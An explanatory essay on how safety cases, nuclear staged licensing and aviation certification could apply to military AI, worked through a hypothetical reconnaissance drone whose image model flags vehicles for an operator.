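# Safety-case lifecycles for military AI systems

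## What a safety case is, and which military AI systems need one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and researchers and regulators have begun to apply the method to artificial intelligence. Most writers quote the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the standard that binds British defence contractors. The definition also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". These are separate requirements, since an argument can be persuasive but invalid, or valid but too long for the people who must act on it to follow.

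The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for British military flying, covers the content of a safety case in five questions. What is the system, and where will it operate? What could go wrong? How bad could that be? What has been done, or can be done, about it? What happens if it goes wrong anyway?

A hypothetical drone, with invented performance figures, shows how this works for military AI. The drone is a small, unarmed reconnaissance aircraft with a camera and a trained image model. The model flags vehicles it classifies as military on an operator's screen, and the operator looks at each one and decides whether to request a strike. The model flags 95% of the military vehicles in view and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones.

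### Claims, context and evidence

A safety case has a single claim at the top. Engineers break it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to settle with a test report, an analysis or a training record. They also write down the context in which the claims hold and any assumptions they have made without proof.

Safety-case arguments are usually drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s and owes a good deal to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. The reference text is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is the reasoning that connects a claim to the claims beneath it. A circle holds a "solution", which is a reference to evidence. A round-ended box holds context, and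 an oval marked A holds an assumption. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows run from a claim to its context. A hollow diamond under a box marks a branch that nobody has argued yet.

In words, a small part of the drone's safety case might run like this:

- Goal G1: The recognition system is acceptably safe for flagging vehicles to an operator on reconnaissance flights.
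- Context C1: Flights take place in daylight, over open country, with the drone's own camera.
- Context C2: "Acceptably safe" means that the duty holder, the named person accountable for risk to life, judges the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.
- Strategy S1: Argue over each identified hazard in turn.
- Assumption A1: The list of hazards is complete.
- Goal G2: Wrong flags on civilian vehicles very rarely lead to a strike.
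- Goal G3: Missed military vehicles do not leave friendly troops without warning. (Undeveloped.)
- Goal G4, supporting G2: The model wrongly flags no more than 2% of civilian vehicles. Solution Sn1: test report.
- Goal G5, supporting G2: Operators recognise and reject nearly all wrong flags. Solution Sn2: records of operator trials.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to unintended death, injury or damage. For example, if an AI system has flagged a family car as military, that is a hazard, and a strike on the car is the accident that may follow.

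G4 and G5 support G2 only together. If operators accept flags without checking them, a 2% error rate is not enough to establish G2. GSN also forbids loops, so a claim may not support itself even indirectly. For example, an engineer might defend the model's errors by saying that operators will catch them, while the trainers tell operators to rely on the flags because the model is so accurate. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but a diagram of both would show that they depend on each other.

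A1 is the weakest line because it requires knowledge that the manufacturer may not have, and in GSN an assumption is deliberately left unsupported. The guidance volume of the Ministry of Defence standard *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives the example of a winch. Its maker can foresee trapped hands, but other hazards depend on how a force uses the winch, and for those the maker relies on the customer's written description of intended use.

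The Safety-Critical Systems Club says the notation only documents what an author asserts, so that a reader can challenge it, and doesn't make the argument true. Simpler diagrams are also adequate. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a cut-down version of the notation, and the Military Aviation Authority drew its own worked example in PowerPoint. The same manual warns more sharply against collecting evidence without an argument to connect it, a fault that its auditors often found. For the drone, a folder of test reports would not explain why those tests, in those conditions, justify G1.

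### Approval by argument and approval by rule

Under the older way of approving a dangerous machine, a regulator prescribes features and tests, and an inspector checks each one. According to the Military Aviation Authority, British workplace safety worked largely like this until 1974. Each industry had its own rules, usually written after an accident, and regulators could not keep them up to date with new technology. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace the alternative, the safety case, to the nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal, and the people who build and run the machine, who know it best, have to show how they meet it.

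A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that following a standard or using the best available tests is not enough to show this. Suppose a rule instead required any recognition model to score above 90% on an approved set of images. The drone's model might pass, and would then hold the same certificate whether the drone was used in a desert, a port or a city at rush hour.

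In practice the two methods overlap. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to include evidence of compliance with laws and standards in the safety case, so compliance becomes part of the argument. For AI, there is little such evidence to include. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) allows for projects that cannot demonstrate compliance because no suitable AI standard exists, and relies instead on the safety case's argument, testing and continued monitoring.

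It is harder to say whether safety cases prevent accidents. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review criticised safety cases that had become paperwork exercises. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that there is no robust evidence that it works and that industries adopt it because it looks sensible. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. The best reason to use one for military AI is probably that nobody yet knows enough to write a list of rules instead.

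### Why a sound case can become false

A safety claim is true or false only in a stated context. A short calculation for the drone shows how much the context matters.

Suppose the drone first flies over a front line that most civilians have fled, where half of all vehicles are military. Out of 1,000 vehicles the model flags 475 of the 500 military ones and 10 of the 500 civilian ones, so about one flag in fifty is wrong. Now a commander sends the same drone over a town behind the lines, where 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military. The model flags nine or ten of those and about twenty of the 990 civilian vehicles. Two flags in three are wrong. In general, if a share *p* of the vehicles is military, the wrong share of all flags is

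0.02(1 − *p*) / [0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)].

The software and both error rates are unchanged, so G4 is still true and the test report behind it is still accurate. G5 is now in doubt, and so is G2, which depends on it. If the operators in the trials saw front-line traffic, where flags were nearly always right, their record is poor evidence of how operators will perform when they must reject most flags. The calculation may also be too favorable to the model, because it assumes constant error rates, and unfamiliar vehicles or a different background could worsen them.

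For this reason the Ministry of Defence counts changes in the operating environment, along with incidents and accidents, as sources of counter-evidence, its term for evidence that may refute a safety claim. An order to redeploy can therefore undermine a safety case even if no incident or accident has occurred. Airlines face this problem less often. According to the Military Aviation Authority, commercial flying happens in a stable and well-understood setting, so the manufacturer, the maintainer and the airline can each make the safety argument for their own part separately.

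Engineers try to contain the problem with operating limits, which AI specialists call the operational design domain. These are the conditions in which the system has been shown to work acceptably, such as terrain, weather, sensor and type of target. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) brings the proposed operating envelope into the safety case from the concept and design stages. An earlier edition, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7 Equipment design manufacture and maintenance*, calls for regular review of the limits in service, because operator training, procedures, surroundings and neighbouring equipment all change. Limits for a recognition model are harder to keep than limits for an airframe. A pilot has a dial that shows when the aircraft is too fast, but the drone's operator has no instrument that measures the share of civilian cars on the road below. C1 also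 does not mention the mix of traffic.

Verification tests the case by checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation tests it by checking that the system meets the user's need. The drone's model could reach 95% and 2% on a fair test and so pass verification. But if the enemy were fighting from commandeered pickup trucks, the model would fail validation, because "military vehicle" was the wrong requirement.

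Both checks recur through the lifecycle, which runs from the first statement of a need to the system's withdrawal. UK defence divides it into concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service use and disposal. The safety case is meant to develop alongside the system. The Military Aviation Authority uses a sequence of three versions from Tim Kelly, whose York thesis shaped much of the method: a preliminary case once the requirements are known, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before use. Nuclear and aviation regulators tie permission to proceed to stages like these. A team that starts late tends to produce what the manual calls an "apologetic" safety case, "the best argument we can create from the evidence we have". Machine learning also strains the sequence, because a team that retrains its model every month goes back through design and testing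 each time.

### What counts as harm

A safety case for a weapon covers unintended harm to a force's own members, to allies and to civilians. The Ministry of Defence defines an accident as an event or sequence of events that causes *unintended* death or injury, so the death of a lawful target the user meant to kill does not count as a failure. The basis for protecting foreign civilians is weaker, because the standard rests on a British employer's legal duty of care and British safety law does not apply overseas. Ministerial policy instead calls for results there that are at least as good, so far as reasonably practicable. The law of armed conflict also protects civilians, but through targeting rules and legal review.

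Harm from misidentification is better treated as unintended, even when no part breaks and the missile hits what the operator aimed at. If a recognition model flags a farmer's lorry as a military vehicle, the operator agrees, and the strike kills the driver, the death is as unintended as one in a crash, because the operator meant to hit a military vehicle and nobody meant to harm a farmer. The harm could be classed as intended because the operator meant to destroy the lorry, and so left to lawyers and targeting staff, but that would leave the most obvious failure of a recognition model outside its own safety case.

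Wrong flags are also hard to interpret because the model is expected to produce some, at a specified rate of two for every hundred civilian vehicles. The Ministry of Defence recognises that some systems, including autonomous ones, behave unexpectedly by design, and wants each unexpected behaviour analysed to determine whether it is part of the design or evidence against the safety claim. The drone's engineers could learn very little from a single wrongly flagged lorry, but ten in a hundred would be evidence against the claim.

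The model misses one military vehicle in twenty, and a missed vehicle could go on to shell friendly infantry. The defence standard treats performance as part of safety where it creates a risk to life, so G3 belongs in the safety case even though a miss looks more like a performance failure. Meeting G3 also makes G2 harder to meet. A lower threshold for raising a flag would make the model catch more tanks but also flag more lorries, which shifts risk from soldiers to civilians. A safety case that counted only one of these errors would leave out this trade-off.

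### Four kinds of system

Many military AI systems do not need a safety case. The Ministry of Defence applies its safety standard to products, services and systems that carry a risk to life. A language model for personnel work does not obviously endanger anyone, though it still falls under the department's general AI directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The systems that can cause deaths are of four kinds, which fail in different ways.

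Among the military AI systems that need a safety case, those that control vehicles pose the most familiar risks. An aircraft, boat or truck steered by software can cause unintended harm by hitting something or falling on someone, and civilian engineers have long experience with similar failures and their remedies. For early uses in aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority recommends models that stay fixed after training, with conventionally built monitors to keep the whole system within bounds. It expects serious difficulty in certifying systems that keep adapting in flight.

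A target-recognition model, like the drone's, fails by giving a wrong label or missing one, and this causes harm only when a person or another machine acts on the output. The safety case therefore has to cover whoever reads the label as well, which is why it includes G5 alongside G4.

Errors are hard to see in decision-support software, which proposes or ranks options for a human to decide on. Someone can check afterwards whether a lorry was military, but a proposed plan of attack or a ranked list of targets may be poor without being plainly false. The Ministry of Defence observes that mistakes in such digital systems tend to be subtler because the output is not physical, and that believable but wrong text from a language model can mislead an operator. An accuracy figure such as "95% correct" may not exist for these systems, because nobody can count correct answers where there is no agreed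 answer.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It can fail in any of the ways above, with no one to stop the error before it causes harm.

The boundaries depend more on how a system is used than on its code. Engineers could load the drone's model, unaltered, into a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and dives on its target. The test report Sn1 would still be accurate, but claim G5 and the operator trials that support it would no longer apply. Two out of three dives over the town behind the lines would be at civilian vehicles.

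## How nuclear regulators approve a plant stage by stage

In Britain, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Once licensed, the operator must justify safety again at each stage of the plant's life, and ONR can hold up the project until it accepts the justification. Military AI projects could adopt this sequence, and some writers argue that they should also adopt the limits on risk that go with it.

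### From first design to decommissioning

ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide inspectors have used since June 2026, lists typical stages from early design to the final clearing of the site. ONR does not impose the list, and operators may merge or split stages. It holds more firmly to the principle that an operator should have an adequate safety case for a stage before starting it and carry forward any assumption or unresolved problem from the previous stage.

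Operators often call the first document a preliminary safety report. It identifies the main hazards over the plant's whole life, sets the safety criteria and shows in broad terms how the design is likely to meet them. Little evidence exists yet, so ONR expects mostly principles and statements of intent. ONR sometimes assesses a reactor design at this stage, before granting any licence. Its main sanction is then to refuse the licence later. By the end of the stage, the operator has fixed the criteria that later reports must meet.

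The pre-construction report covers the detailed design. The operator must show that the design meets the safety objectives, with evidence on the plant's systems and their reliability, and list whatever still needs confirming. ONR may refuse to let construction start, or let it start but stop it at a later point. The layout is close to permanent once the walls are up, so ONR wants confidence beforehand that the structure will work as intended and that the layout does not rule out safe operation. Designers must classify any later changes by their importance to safety, and ONR can hold up the important ones.

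Before commissioning, the focus shifts from the plant as designed to the plant as built. Operators often split commissioning in two, testing first without radioactive material and then with it, and write a safety case for each part. They have to show that the safety systems work, confirm the operating limits and check that earlier assumptions still hold. ONR asks them to list anything that will remain unproven until the plant runs and to justify going ahead without that proof. ONR may refuse to let nuclear material onto the site for a new installation, refuse the next phase of commissioning, or refuse operation. When commissioning ends, the operator has a full record of the tests and a settled set of operating limits.

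The operational safety case needs fully developed arguments and evidence. The operator uses it to set the operating rules, which are the limits and conditions the plant must always stay within, and the requirements for maintenance and training. ONR can require its approval for any of these rules, and the operator may not then change an approved rule without further approval. ONR can also require its consent before the operator restarts the plant after a maintenance shutdown.

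The operator reviews the whole safety case against current standards and the plant's actual condition at least every ten years, unless it can justify a longer gap. ONR's model timetable for a high-hazard plant takes about five years. The operator finishes its plan two years before submitting the review, ONR gives its decision about a year after submission, and the operator completes any remaining improvements two years after that. The plant is usually running while the operator writes the review, so a periodic review is less like an application than the earlier reports. If the operator can't show that the plant will be safe until the next review, it needs an interim safety case and a plan for reaching a definite shutdown date.

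After operation ends, one safety case covers tasks such as removing the fuel, and a later decommissioning case covers dismantling. Old safety equipment may no longer suit the work, so the operator has to say which safety functions are still needed and what will perform them. ONR may refuse to let the work move to its next stage, and it can order an operator to begin decommissioning. The operator should have had an outline plan for these stages since the early design. The final report has to show that the site meets the criteria for giving up its licence.

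### Licence conditions and hold points

Every site licence carries 36 standard conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out in full. Condition 14 requires the operator to have arrangements for producing safety cases from design to decommissioning, and condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The hold points come mainly from conditions 19 to 22 and condition 35, which cover construction, design changes, commissioning, modifications and decommissioning. Under each of these conditions, the operator divides the work into stages where appropriate. ONR can specify that the operator needs its consent to begin the work or to move from one stage to the next.

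Under Condition 31, ONR can order the operator to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site, and the operator may not start it again without ONR's consent.

In practice ONR often uses "derived" powers, which operators grant to it in their own procedures. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) distinguishes these from "primary" powers, which are written into the licence conditions. An operator that ignores a primary power commits an offence. Derived powers have no basis in statute, but they are quicker to use and easier to adapt, and if an operator ignores one, ONR can fall back on its primary powers.

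Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, passed one such hold point in November 2021, when ONR agreed that bulk installation of mechanical and electrical equipment could begin. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the step needed no new licence, but the operator first had to present evidence to ONR.

ONR can hold up construction before any nuclear fuel is on site, partly to stop operators from closing off options. An operator could otherwise build a flaw into the plant and later argue that removing it would cost too much to be reasonably practicable. A military AI project can run into the same problem well before its drone flies, for instance by buying a large batch of cameras that can't tell a lorry from a missile launcher from the planned flying height.

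### Why the operator owns the safety case

The operator writes the safety case or pays someone else to write it, and owns it either way. The law places the duty to keep people safe on whoever runs the plant. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, states that a licence holder cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety. The operator's staff also need the document most. Control-room staff work within its limits, maintenance crews follow its inspection schedule, and directors rely on it for an accurate account of the risks they are taking.

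The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006 shows what can go wrong when a safety case belongs to the people who wrote it. ONR, citing the official review, reports that operators at RAF Kinloss did not know the original safety case existed, and that only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

Nuclear operators have had a milder form of the same trouble. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR said it wanted safety cases to become practical working documents again, after a government taskforce had called for a fundamental reset. Ownership also requires competence, so ONR expects an operator that buys analysis from consultants to have the technical ability to understand the work and act on it. An army that bought the drone's recognition model would likewise need people able to question the test report Sn1. Since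 June 2026 ONR has also expected operators to disclose where they have used AI to draft a safety case or analyse evidence for one.

An operator has a motive to find its own plant safe. Each licence holder must therefore consult a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of its operations, and must give ONR its reasons if it intends to reject the committee's advice. ONR must also protect its own independence, because if it helped to write a safety case, it would later be judging its own work. It warns inspectors that operators may take early or frequent involvement as acceptance of a draft.

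### Risk limits and probabilistic analysis

British law requires nuclear operators to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, but does not set a permitted number of deaths. ONR's inspectors use numerical limits to help judge whether an operator has done this. Above the "basic safety level", ONR regards the risk as unacceptable. Below the "regulatory focus level", inspectors stop asking for improvements, provided the risk estimate is credible. Between the two levels, the operator must show that further reductions are not reasonably practicable.

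For any one person's risk of death from a radiation accident, ONR's draft puts the upper line at 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower at 1 in 1,000,000. Separate limits apply to accidents that could kill 100 people or more, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for the whole site. A further set covers accidents at a single facility by the radiation dose they could give someone outside the site, in millisieverts (mSv):

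| Dose to a person off the site | Unacceptable if more frequent than | Inspectors stop pressing if less frequent than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | once a year | once in 100 years |
| 1–10 mSv | once in 10 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 10–100 mSv | once in 100 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 100–1,000 mSv | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| over 1,000 mSv | once in 10,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

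To compare a complex plant with these limits, engineers use probabilistic safety analysis. They list the faults that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that each barrier against it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pump fails once in ten years, the automatic shutdown fails once in 10,000 attempts and the backup cooling fails once in 100. All three fail together with a frequency of

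0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 a year,

or once in ten million years. The analysts add up all such sequences, then estimate the chance that a person nearby would receive a fatal dose, given the distance, the wind and the weather.

The multiplication works only if the barriers fail independently. If a flood that comes once in 10,000 years would disable the pump, the shutdown system and the backup together, the accident is about a thousand times more likely than the calculated figure. ONR lists among the symptoms of a poor safety case the use of probabilistic analysis to justify "doing nothing" without regard to the limitations of the analysis. It also won't accept an operator's argument that a raised risk is tolerable merely because it will be brief. A commander might well make that argument for a month-long operation.

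Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the limits to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power equal to the risks that people normally accept in daily life, about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, which is the same as ONR's upper line. His lower figure, a target for designers, was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. The paper gives this figure both as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths a year per million people (10⁻⁷), so it is either a hundred times or ten times stricter than ONR's lower line.

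Even the nuclear industry has not settled these numbers. In a consultation opened in July, ONR (2026) proposed renaming its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators", to make clear that they guide inspectors and are not goals for operators. It also raised some of the lower lines for radiation doses, in one case from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year for people living off the site. ONR planned to publish the final principles by the end of 2026. In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the taskforce argued that government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. Ministers told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review the framework, and ONR intends to update its own framework once the panel reports.

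### Safety studies for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons also go through staged approval. ONR's standard licence conditions, with a variation on property transactions, apply to the sites of AWE, the company that makes Britain's warheads. They govern work on the sites but not the use of a weapon in the field.

The US military's safety studies come closer to what a military AI system would need, because they cover the whole weapon system, including the aircraft or missile that delivers the warhead. A study group carries out an initial safety study while designers can still change the system. A pre-operational study, done before the system enters service, helps set the safety rules that crews must obey. Operational reviews check whether the system and its rules remain adequate in use.

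The group judges the system against four standards, none of them numerical. Positive measures must prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent deliberate arming or launch without authority, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure. These studies show that a military can examine equipment, crews and procedures together, in stages. But nearly all the hazards they address arise when nobody has ordered the weapon's use, whereas the drone's model is most dangerous during ordinary, authorised use, when it flags the wrong vehicle. The US Defense Department also runs the studies and fields the weapons itself, so the studies lack the separation between operator and regulator that ONR provides.

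### Whether anyone can justify AI to a nuclear regulator

The safety consultancy Adelard has studied for ONR how an AI system might fare under nuclear regulation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that two problems, defining the correct behaviour and testing for it, are "effectively insurmountable with the currently available technologies for all but the simplest applications". Engineers therefore cannot yet justify as high a reliability claim for an AI component as they can for conventional software. Even if a model performs very well, its makers may have no way to show how rarely it fails.

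British nuclear operators justify a computer system by showing that its developers followed excellent practice throughout and by commissioning an independent assessment of the finished product. Adelard finds that machine learning weakens both forms of justification.

In good practice, engineers trace each requirement into the design so that they can find and remove faults, but a trained model has no such trail. The drone's developers might ask for a system that recognises military vehicles, but the labelled training images determine what it counts as one. If the model mistakes horseboxes for missile launchers, the developers can retrain it, but retraining may change its output on every other image and introduce new errors. Independent assessors can do little more than test the model from outside. Its output can change abruptly between similar images, so success on two of them does not guarantee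 success on a third that lies between them.

Adelard limits most of its analysis to models that stop learning before deployment. If a model kept learning in use, the operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

Even so, Adelard sees a way to justify AI in nuclear work. If an AI system removes more risk than it adds, and the remaining risk is tolerable, an operator may be able to argue that using it keeps risk as low as reasonably practicable. The argument would have to cover the whole system, including the people who supervise the AI and any simpler software that monitors it. Adelard also suggests tuning some systems to err on the safe side, as a face-recognition lock can by keeping people out when it is unsure. The drone has no safe side, because reducing wrong flags increases missed vehicles, and vice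 versa.

### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that military AI should meet the risk thresholds that safety-critical and defence systems already have to meet. They point out that Starr, who had helped to develop the Hiroshima bomb and worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union, did not treat that race as a reason to accept more risk. They accuse AI companies of using a race with China to justify accepting more risk.

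Khlaaf and Myers West also object to who decides how much risk is acceptable. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks and leave that decision to others. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that because no public body has set thresholds for AI, the companies that build the systems are deciding how many deaths are acceptable. They also think the companies have muddled the method. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, describes a target "based on a safety case", but a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target someone has already set.

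They give the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems as an example of proper thresholds. A level 1 system may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, which allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

The drone example shows how strict such a threshold would be. Suppose the drone watches the town behind the lines and sees 1,000 vehicles a day, 990 of them civilian. With an error rate of 2%, the model produces about 7,200 wrong flags a year. If 50,000 people live in the town, ONR's upper line of 1 in 10,000 would allow five deaths a year, or two or three mistaken strikes if each kills two people. The operator and anyone else who checks a target before a strike could therefore let through only about one wrong flag in 2,900, which falls within level 3. Reaching ONR's lower line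 would mean letting through only about one in 290,000, which is beyond level 4. This calculation assumes that everyone in the town faces the same risk. People who drive every day would face more, so protecting them to the same standard would require still fewer errors.

The exercise is useful because it turns a vague worry about civilian harm into a figure that operator trials could support or refute. It is harder to say whether the figure is right. Starr derived the upper limit from the risks of everyday life, which are far higher in a war zone. Recalculating the limit from local conditions would give the least protection to the people already in most danger. Keeping the peacetime limit avoids this, but might rule out a system that would have saved more lives than it took. ONR allows exceptions to its own upper line. An old plant that exceeds it may keep running for a time if no further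 improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West accept that setting thresholds for AI could take years or decades and must account for whether human rights law or the law of armed conflict applies. This is hard to reconcile with their demand that military AI comply with established thresholds now. They make a stronger case for the procedure than for any particular number. Under that procedure, a public body would first set the limit, and the developer would then have to show that the system meets it.

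The UK is more permissive in defence, where a project may justify an AI system by showing that it is no riskier than the human or system it replaces. An advantage of this test is that the comparison is realistic, because commanders will look for targets with or without AI, and the likely alternative to the drone's model is a tired analyst who watches the same video and also makes mistakes. The test also lets people ask which of the two makes fewer errors without first deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

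Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure because AI fails in different and less predictable ways, which an average can hide. Ten drones running the same model will all misread the same kind of lorry, whereas human analysts would probably make different mistakes from one another.

The result also depends on what the project counts. Suppose analysts working without the model wrongly flag 3% of civilian vehicles but have time to examine only 200 a day, so they produce six wrong flags a day. The model has a lower error rate, 2%, but it examines all 990 vehicles and produces about twenty wrong flags a day. The people in the town therefore face more than three times the daily danger, even though the model is safer per vehicle. If the drone replaces a foot patrol, the comparison also has to weigh soldiers' lives saved against civilian lives put at risk, and a phrase like "no riskier"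 gives no method for doing so.

Comparing an AI system with humans is not enough on its own, because it sets no ceiling on risk and would allow the system to be as bad as whatever came before it. An absolute limit alone is also not enough, because it gives no credit for improving on current practice. ONR's framework combines the two. Risk above a certain level is normally unacceptable, and below that level there is a duty to choose the safer option where reasonably practicable. Adelard applies the same reasoning to AI, counting net benefits only if the remaining risk is tolerable. Military AI could follow this model, but someone would have to set the upper level for people in a war zone, and the nuclear figures cannot simply be carried over.

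### What the nuclear method relies on

Staged approval works for a reactor partly because a reactor stays in one place. Engineers estimate the risk to people outside the site using local weather records, the size of the nearby population and a definite location for the person at risk. The operator has to update the safety case if the surroundings change, but a new housing estate takes years to build, whereas a military drone can move from one population to another in an afternoon.

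A reactor's design is also stable. Operators modify reactors, but they classify each change by its importance to safety, and ONR can hold up the significant ones. The plant therefore changes slowly enough for a full review every ten years to make sense. If developers retrained a recognition model every month, it would go through 120 versions between two such reviews.

Reactor engineers can also rely on known physics, experimental data and tested computer models. ONR recognises that an operator can sometimes show that a dangerous sequence of events is physically impossible, but nobody can rule out the drone's model mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. Unlike earthquakes and floods, an enemy can also study a system and look for ways round it. An enemy who learns what the model recognises will disguise vehicles accordingly, and may make them look civilian.

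Finally, ONR can order a plant to shut down and stay shut until ONR consents to a restart. ONR does not own the plant or sell its electricity. In military operations, by contrast, the force that wants to fly a drone is usually also the one with the power to ground it.

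## How aircraft are approved, in civil and military aviation

Civil aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and they can ground the whole fleet later if the design proves dangerous. British military aviation relies on a safety case owned by whoever flies the aircraft, and its regulator is part of the Ministry of Defence. Both methods require engineers to explain how a design produces the behaviour they claim for it, which they can do for conventional software but much less well for a trained model.

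### Type certification and failure classes

To have a new airliner's design approved, the manufacturer applies for a type certificate from an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The two sides agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance with each. The manufacturer then supplies analyses and the results of ground and flight tests, and the authority issues the certificate once it accepts them. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

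The authority keeps supervising the design for as long as the type flies. The manufacturer must report dangerous failures, and the authority can respond with an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft of that type. Design changes also need approval, and significant ones need new evidence.

During certification, engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its effect. For large airliners, the class sets both a maximum frequency and a "design assurance level" for any software involved:

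| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum frequency per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
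| Minor | Slight extra workload or inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flying hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

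Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so authorities do not ask for a software failure rate. Instead, they use the software's level to set how carefully developers must work. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. Its objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and change control. At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives.

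The severity of a failure often depends on how people respond to it. MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it. Pilots could not do so in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

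The level that the drone's recognition model should have depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the system. Mislabelling a lorry does not affect the drone's flight, so an assessment confined to flight would put the failure in the lowest class, for which DO-178C has no objectives. An assessment that also considered harm to the people in the lorry would put it in one of the top two classes. Civil practice gives engineers little help in choosing the boundary, because pictures from a civil aircraft's camera rarely lead to anyone's death.

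### Tracing a requirement to the code

DO-178C relies on links between requirements and code that reviewers can follow in both directions. Suppose the drone must warn its operator when the battery runs low. The developers turn this into a software requirement (warn below 20% charge), then into a more detailed one (compare the latest reading with 20 and set the warning if it is lower), and finally into a few lines of code. A reviewer can start from the requirement and find the code, or start from any line of code and find the reason for it. Testers also work from the requirement, for example by testing readings of 19%, 20% and 21%.

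The developers then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. If tests written from the requirements don't run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Developers can use this check to find functions that nobody asked for.

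Developers can trace only part of a trained network to its requirements. They can trace the program that runs the network, since it only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. But what the network recognises depends on its weights, often millions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit labelled images. Nobody chose a particular weight to meet a particular requirement, and a reviewer who asks why a weight has its value can learn only that it reduced errors in training. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on a draft standard for machine learning, describes this low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

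The coverage measures are also much less informative for a neural network. A single photograph passes through every layer, so one test can run nearly every statement in the program. The drone's developers could report almost complete coverage after testing the model on one picture of a lorry, without knowing how it handles other pictures.

The drone's developers also treat errors differently, accepting in advance that some flags will be wrong. For SAE International and EUROCAE, safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and deciding how much error is acceptable. Such a safety claim is statistical and depends on the images used in the test.

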